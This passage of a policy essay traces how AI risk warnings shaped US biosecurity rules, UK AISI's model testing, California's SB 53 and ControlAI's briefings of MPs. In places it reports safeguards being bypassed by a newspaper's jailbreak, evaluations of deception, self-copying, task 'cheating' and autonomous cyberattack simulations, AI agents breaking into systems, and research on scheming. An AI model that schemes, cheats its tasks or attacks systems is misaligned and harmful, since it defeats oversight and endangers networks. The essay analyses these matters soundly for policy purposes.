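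Screening also has technical limits. The New York Times describes a 2025 study in *Science* in which AI tools produced thousands of altered sequences for dangerous agents that sellers' software failed to detect. The researchers proposed a fix for the software.

Trump did return to part of Biden's approach to developers, as Fortune (2026) had anticipated in May 2026. An order he signed on 2 June lets companies submit new models for government review before release. But the review is voluntary, focuses on cyber risks and does not cover biology, according to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026). Of the six steps from briefing to policy, the biological provisions reached the stage of a binding decision in 2023. But the reporting duty ended with Biden's presidency, and Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the screening framework within months.

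### Was the warning right?

The large comparison that Casagrande wanted came almost three years after his briefing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

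The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the cell-growing result came close (P = 0.059). People with chatbots tended to get further through the steps of each task, but they became less convinced over time that the chatbots were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

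So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

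This counts against the more alarming interpretation of the 2023 briefing, that a chatbot could soon enable an amateur to make bioweapons. It also shows why tests of knowledge can be misleading. The New York Times mentions a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work, yet chatbots from around the same time gave novices at most modest help in doing that work.

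The trial doesn't refute Casagrande, though. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so they did not test whether a chatbot helps people acquire them, which is what the box was meant to show. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and better tools may help more.

Developers' statements about newer models are mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told The New York Times that the chatbot conversations its reporters had collected were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic accepted that AI posed risks, but distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. The companies have an interest in reassuring the public, and their statements are not laboratory tests. The newspaper also used a standard technique to get past ChatGPT's safeguards,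 and the chatbot then discussed details of the virus from the 2023 demonstration.

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing real attempts at misuse. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the company's report before publication, said it contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

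Such people already have training and laboratories. Casagrande had included them in his 2023 statement, writing that a model could tell an experienced scientist about parts of weapons work that scientists never formally study. Richard Moulange, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the field has focused too much on novices and that mid-tier actors pose the greater danger. Hong and colleagues tested only novices, so their result offers little reassurance about experienced scientists or mid-tier actors.

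## Britain: from a 2023 risk assessment to a government testing institute

The British government hired people to test AI models, whereas Biden ordered developers to tell the US government about their models. Britain set up its testing within seven months in 2023, without passing a law.

### The turn of 2023

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its plans in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. Ministers planned no new regulator and no immediate law.

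On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Downing Street, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety and said the three companies had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. He also chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly called for a slower race towards AGI, to chair an expert taskforce.

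The May meeting does not explain all of this, because the government had announced the taskforce and its first £100 million in April, when the main aim was to build up Britain's own AI capability. Sunak could also have read the warnings in the newspapers. Researchers had called for a pause in an open letter in March, and in late May the heads of the same three companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The meeting probably mattered more for access, which only the companies could grant.

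By September, the government was telling Parliament about "significant new risks" in the ministerial statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) and preparing to host the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In late October it published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with two supporting papers. Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that the analysis included an assessment by the intelligence agencies and that publishing it was highly unusual. The supporting paper on generative AI up to 2025 most resembles such an assessment. Its main judgement was that AI would more likely amplify existing threats than create new ones, though it would make some threats faster and larger. The discussion paper relies largely on published research. The intelligence reporting remains secret, so readers can't tell whether the agencies knew anything that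 outside researchers did not.

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks, and Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. In his October speech, he had argued that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models. He had also asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, so the institute gave it both a way to get information and a reason to delay legislation.

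The institute outlasted Sunak's government, which lost the 2024 election, and then Keir Starmer's, which Andy Burnham's replaced in July 2026. Unlike Biden's reporting duty, it reached the last step on the scale from briefing to policy, which is lasting effect.

### How the institute works

UK AISI gets access to many models before release under voluntary agreements with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

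The testers then measure what the model can do in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and try to get round its safeguards. A minister told the House of Lords that the testers had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months, including tests for deception and models copying themselves, according to Westminster Brief. They also study what they call "cheating", in which a model breaks the rules of its task. Their research suggests that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*.

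The developer hears about weaknesses privately and can fix them before release, which may make a model safer without any action by ministers. When the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said that the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Testers still found some way round every system they tested. Developers had their own reasons to improve, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the institute's work.

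The institute is part of the government, so it advises ministers directly. It also publishes reports on some individual models, as well as the *Trends Report*, which the government said was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, by its own count. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Its current budget is hard to isolate. The government added £500 million for testing frontier AI in the 2026 Budget, but that money must also cover AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

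No statute gives the institute power over developers. The institute's testers can use a model much as a customer would once it is on public sale. But they need the developer's consent to get access to it before release, to test it with its safeguards off, or to use it at all if the company supplies it only to chosen partners.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too powerful for general release. UK AISI had early access to the model. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that the institute had been running cyber tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos with older models.

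In one kind of test, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

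The simulation was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize Mythos for setting off alarms. The testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focused on industrial equipment.

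A month later, a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend.

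The best-documented response was the institute's advice that organisations install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. The institute also referred them to Cyber Essentials, a long-standing scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The two bodies had published joint advice on how defenders could prepare for frontier AI and use it themselves, but they did so before the Mythos results appeared, so the published results can't have prompted it.

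Ministers took a larger step on 12 October, when Narayan said in a speech that he and two other ministers would lead the "urgent use" of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. Government teams had already found over 400 software flaws this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

The plan fits what UK AISI had learned about Mythos. By then, though, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. Narayan warned that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The incidents alone may have prompted him to act, while the test results may have mattered more for the choice of remedy.

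### Losing access

In July 2026 Oxford researchers warned MPs that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced models. They calculated that the country hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). They were mainly concerned with Britain's ability to use AI, but soon its testers could not rely on access to the models either.

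On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A US official explained that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

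Henry de Zoete, a director of UK AISI, told a Commons committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that by 12 October British scientists were testing the latest models again, after work with developers and the US government.

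A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A company would also have to weigh its duty under British law against a request from its own government.

### The missing law

When Labour came to power in 2024, it promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would consult on them soon. More than a year later there had been no consultation, according to the PoliticsHome opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that his successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no AI bill.

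The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. The next day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support a backbench bill to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work). The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill. Ministers were "exploring" narrower measures. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

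Ministers mainly argue that regulators should control most AI at the point of use because it has so many uses. In July a minister cited drug discovery and help for teachers as examples in the Lords, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said the government wanted regulation to support growth and would legislate where it found gaps. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, also opposes a single AI regulator and wants existing ones to balance AI principles against their duties on growth, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

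This is a reasonable way to regulate a chatbot in a school or a hospital. It is much less suitable for dangers that arise before anyone deploys the model. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no regulator of schools or medicines would have been responsible for them.

In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after that attack. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funder.

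The fullest reply to the government came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal power to get access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt dangerous development. Companies had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, with UK AISI supplying technical evidence. Keeping the two bodies separate might help UK AISI stay on good terms with developers, because the regulator would issue the penalties.

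On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Jack Miller of the technology company HelmGuard makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Cyber security*, noting that the clause applies when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

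Both critics could be right, since a power can cover many companies and still apply only in rare circumstances. If Miller is right, testers would still need voluntary access to models before release, even with the clause.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* of 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

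The next day, Burnham read passages of the four-page letter (2026) aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, as Lynch and Corbett reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. His office published it that afternoon, so outsiders could read the advice almost as soon as he had it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

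The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thinks it took the letter and a cyberattack to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The attack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. He had also discussed the risks with Amodei and Hassabis the day before the letter's date.

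Burnham had called for global AI standards even earlier, on a trip to the United Nations in September, and the £500 million was already in the Budget. He also credited Narayan with improving everyone's understanding over several months. The letter probably strengthened his public warning and may have helped bring about the Cabinet committee, but the attack could have done the same.

Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluations, but he did not announce a power to demand models for testing. On 4 December, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others went to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles launched a set of AI principles. Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against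 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

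## California: an expert report between a veto and a law

California passed a law on frontier AI while British ministers were still postponing theirs. On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of large AI models, and asked academics how California should regulate them. The academics published their report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote. The bills, the report and the governor's messages are public, so readers can compare the experts' advice with the law.

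### The veto

Wiener aimed SB 1047 at models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary in *SB 53* (2025), a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training such a model. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and updated the rules on which models the law covered.

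In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected to choosing models by their size and cost, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. He wanted California's rules to be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how quickly and in what ways models were improving.

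Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor's veto message criticised SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. His office called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said Wiener would have welcomed the governor's input while he could still change the text.

A lack of research was probably not Newsom's only reason for the veto. The state's main business lobby thanked him for it and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Prominent Californian politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, had been nervous about upsetting the technology industry, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

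### The working group and its advice

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Twenty other scholars contributed, all from universities or Carnegie. They included Deborah Raji, who had worried in 2023 that speculative disasters were distracting Congress from present harms.

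The group reviewed existing research and did not test models itself. It relied mainly on the *International AI Safety Report* for the state of the science. It also studied how governments had handled earlier technologies. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on the harm from their products, and oil companies had known more about climate change than they admitted. Early decisions about the design of the internet had proved hard to reverse. The group drew more encouraging lessons from seat belts, building codes and pesticides, where safety rules had not ruined the industries involved.

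The group published a draft on 18 March 2025. The final version lists 24 outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio. The group also received more than 60 public comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Some commenters thought the tobacco comparison unfair, since AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The group kept the comparison, but in the final version it denies suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. It strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and its warning that a broad definition of incidents would overwhelm officials with reports. The group summarised the comments without naming the commenters, so outsiders mostly can't tell what individual companies requested.

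In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group took no position on any bill. Its main recommendations were:

- developers should disclose how they obtain data, manage risks, protect their models and test them before release, and what effects the models have in use
- people who warn about dangers inside a company should have legal protection, possibly including contractors and warnings about conduct that breaks no law
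- independent researchers should be able to test models without fear that a company will ban or sue them
- developers should have to report harmful incidents, while users could do so voluntarily
- the government should be able to change the thresholds that determine who must comply, including what they measure

Newsom had asked how AI was likely to develop, and the group could only partly answer. It described how much models had improved since the veto, but experts still disagreed about whether future progress would be slow or extremely fast. So the group recommended laws that would produce better evidence. This gave legislators a reason to start with disclosure without first settling how dangerous AI would become.

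### Two bills and a report

The table's last column gives the most likely explanation for how SB 53 differs from SB 1047 or, where SB 53 kept a clause, for the form that clause took.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Working group | SB 53 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Avoid relying on computing power alone; be wary of company-size thresholds | Models above 10^26 operations; the fullest duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Industry opposition |
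| Safety plans | Write one before training, take reasonable precautions, publish a redacted copy | Disclose risks and safety practices | Publish a plan and follow it; the state sets no standard for its content | The report, and Wiener's redrafting |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; ability to shut down | Not among its recommendations | No ban and no shutdown duty | Wiener's redrafting after the veto |
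| Outside assessment | Independent audits | More independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Developers describe how they use outside assessors; no audits | Industry opposition |
| Incidents | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report; the public may | The report, for the details |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection, perhaps for contractors too | Protection for employees who work on safety risks | The 2024 bill, then industry opposition |
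| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for repeat offences | No figure | $1 million | Wiener's redrafting, then industry opposition |

SB 1047 would have punished developers whose models caused death, injury or certain other harms, whereas SB 53 fines developers for breaking its rules on disclosure and reporting.

### How SB 53 changed

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the working group published its draft, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The state Senate passed it unanimously on 28 May, almost three weeks before the final report. In July the bill's official subject line still mentioned only foundation models (another name for general-purpose AI models), whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener had already included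 the cluster and the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, so he didn't need the report for either.

The disclosure duties were in the text by 8 July. The report's influence is easier to see here, because the Assembly committee's staff set passages from it beside the clauses meant to implement them. Wiener also said he was drawing on the report's recommendations.

But Wiener could have written a disclosure bill without the working group's help, because he had other models to work from. While SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's decision, Wiener's office issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that described the bill both as enacting the group's recommendations and as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and adopt safety plans. The working group itself noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering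 bills that would make developers publish such plans and undergo annual audits.

In mid-July the committee proposed further changes and justified several of them with the report. Developers would have to say which capabilities they considered dangerous and disclose when a model had them. From 2030 they would also need yearly independent audits, which went further than the group's general support for outside assessment. To spare smaller start-ups, the committee limited the bill to companies with revenue above $100 million.

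By September legislators had removed much of this. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill no longer protected contractors as whistleblowers. The July version had required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but now they would send summaries to a state office in confidence. The Attorney General could no longer change which developers the law covered. Instead, the state technology department will recommend changes each year, which the legislature can ignore.

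The bill's opponents did not get everything they wanted. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and legislators lowered the casualty threshold to 50. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill in September, although Anthropic supported it. According to Industry Insider, some large companies spent millions on a late campaign against the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8.

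The audits are the clearest test of the report's influence. The committee had added them to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment, and legislators removed them when industry objected. The group had called its approach "trust but verify" and warned that disclosure often fails to hold companies to account unless somebody can check it. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who expose them, but it doesn't require an outsider to examine a company's claims or include any of the protection for independent researchers that the group had discussed.

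The revenue threshold also fits poorly with the report. The group had warned that small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, but it accepted that exempting small businesses might make sense if the aim was to help start-ups. Smaller companies with models above the computing threshold must still disclose basic information, as Wiener explained in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters.

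The threshold is even harder to reconcile with Newsom's veto. He had criticised SB 1047 for not covering smaller, specialised models, then signed a bill with the same computing threshold and lighter duties for companies with less revenue. Neither bill covers a small but dangerous biological model, so his complaint about size was probably not the deciding reason for the veto.

Federal politics may explain some of the rest. When the report came out, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. A disclosure law gave federal lawmakers less to object to than a power to stop releases. SB 53 also lets the state designate federal rules that companies can follow instead of its own incident-reporting rules. The working group had recommended consistent rules across jurisdictions too, but a possible federal ban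 was a more pressing reason to allow for them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the law as a path towards "harmonization with the federal government".

### New beliefs, useful text or political cover

Newsom gave the working group much of the credit for SB 53. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called the group's report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and said that the law built on it. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation". The group's three leaders were more restrained, and wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

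There is little sign that the report changed anyone's beliefs about the danger. The legislature had already passed the much stricter SB 1047, and Newsom had accepted the need for safety rules when he vetoed it. The final report contained worrying new evidence, though. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a need for them. This evidence may have made Newsom more willing to act, but he could have learned it from the companies' publications.

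The report probably helped Wiener and the committee with the text, mostly by giving them a coherent, limited set of measures and arguments for each. It offered principles and left the drafting to them. Wiener had also changed his approach for reasons of his own, and the veto alone was probably enough to persuade him that the next bill should be weaker. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), he was stepping back from direct mandates and trying to reach similar goals through transparency.

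Political cover is the best-supported explanation. Newsom had said publicly that he wanted a law grounded in science, and the report let him sign one without appearing to reverse himself. Wiener could tell hesitant colleagues that he was following the governor's own experts. The legislators' choices also fit this explanation. They kept the advice that matched what large developers had already promised to do, and dropped audits when industry resisted.

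Political cover can still change an outcome. Wiener had introduced SB 53 before the group published anything, so Newsom would probably have received a second bill anyway. Without the report, he might have vetoed that one too, or demanded even more cuts. On the scale from briefing to policy, the case reached a binding decision. The report most plausibly contributed by making it easier for Newsom to sign.

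Private records could show whether the report provided political cover, shaped the law's text or changed beliefs. If Newsom's staff told Wiener before March 2025 which terms the governor would accept, and the final law matches them, the report was mainly political cover. If they asked for particular clauses after reading the draft report, it shaped the text. Evidence of changed beliefs would have to come from Newsom or his advisers, such as a memo from late 2024 opposing any state law on frontier models and a later one recommending that he sign SB 53. Votes are less useful because a legislator who opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 may simply have preferred the weaker bill.

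## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

Unlike the experts Newsom chose to advise him, ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, had to persuade politicians to listen. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence because he thinks nobody could control it. Since late 2024 the group has privately briefed well over 100 British parliamentarians and asked them to take a public position. It has published figures on the results, which is rare for private briefings.

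### From a cold approach to a signature

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's briefings. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, but found this too slow and began writing to others without an introduction. Many did not reply at first, so she kept following up. Those who accept get a 45-minute briefing, usually from two people. She tries to end each briefing by asking which colleagues might also be interested.

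She starts with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed. She shows the signatories before making her own arguments because she thinks parliamentarians would not believe an unknown campaigner. Then she explains that engineers train AI systems rather than program them line by line, and do not fully understand the result. She cites research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. She also brings press articles and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

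Then she asks the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's own statement. It repeats that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority. It distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It also calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

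The statement does not call for a ban. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group moved on to discussing a ban in later conversations, as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better. She also holds follow-up meetings to stay in touch with them and advise on particular initiatives.

MPs and aides who saw an early version warned her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and over 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. Others suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replies that independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio share the concern, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

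This is a good answer to the charge of hype, but it doesn't justify a ban. The signatories of the 2023 statement agreed that the risk deserved priority, and some of them run the companies ControlAI wants to stop. In a later article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti acknowledges that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI want to "pace" AI development, but argues that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat.

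### Two success rates

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and about a third of those she met had supported the campaign. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

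The most detailed later figures come from an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza (the online name of a member of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI) and a co-author. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had signed. The post gives a success rate of 48.5 per cent. ControlAI (2026) had already claimed a rate of about one in two for December 2024 to January 2026.

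The earlier rate covers the first months of the campaign, while the 48.5 per cent rate covers a much longer period and leaves out people who supported the campaign before their meeting or signed without one. These exclusions can't explain the rise, because leaving out people who had already agreed should lower the rate or leave it unchanged. The longer period is a more likely reason, since people whom García Martínez briefed in early 2025 had another year to decide, and those she met later could see that colleagues had signed.

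Even at the higher rate, meetings do not account for every signature. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. If 48.5 per cent of them produced a new supporter, meetings added about 80 supporters. The other 45 or so signed without a meeting or supported the campaign before they had one.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The Torchbearer paper compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns to assess whether 125 signatures was a lot. The campaigns differed in size, method and subject. Two are hard to compare with ControlAI because Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The other six sought support from national politicians.

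| Campaign and starting year | Supporters | Time taken | Staff on parliamentary work | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed the statement |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3 to 5 | Backed a referendum on the European Union |
| The Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law |
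| Zero Hour, 2020 | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 | 3 years | 2 at most, informally | Signed open letters |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3 to 5 | Joined a network |
| Results UK, 1986 | Over 375 | 40 years | 6 to 8 | Joined cross-party groups |

The authors conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The claim about speed is reasonable if every parliamentarian counts equally. But the People's Pledge signed up almost twice as many MPs in less time, and the Big Ask gained about 118 MPs a year. Both had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Polls already showed 61 per cent support for a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask,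 had over 100 staff.

ControlAI's rate of about 94 signatures a year is calculated from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers the rate to 75, which is still well above Zero Hour's 45.

The "very high" novelty rating given to ControlAI's issue seems too generous. Sunak had hosted the Bletchley summit a year before the campaign began. ControlAI's talk of extinction was unusual in Parliament, but its main request was for binding rules on powerful models, which Labour had already promised in 2024.

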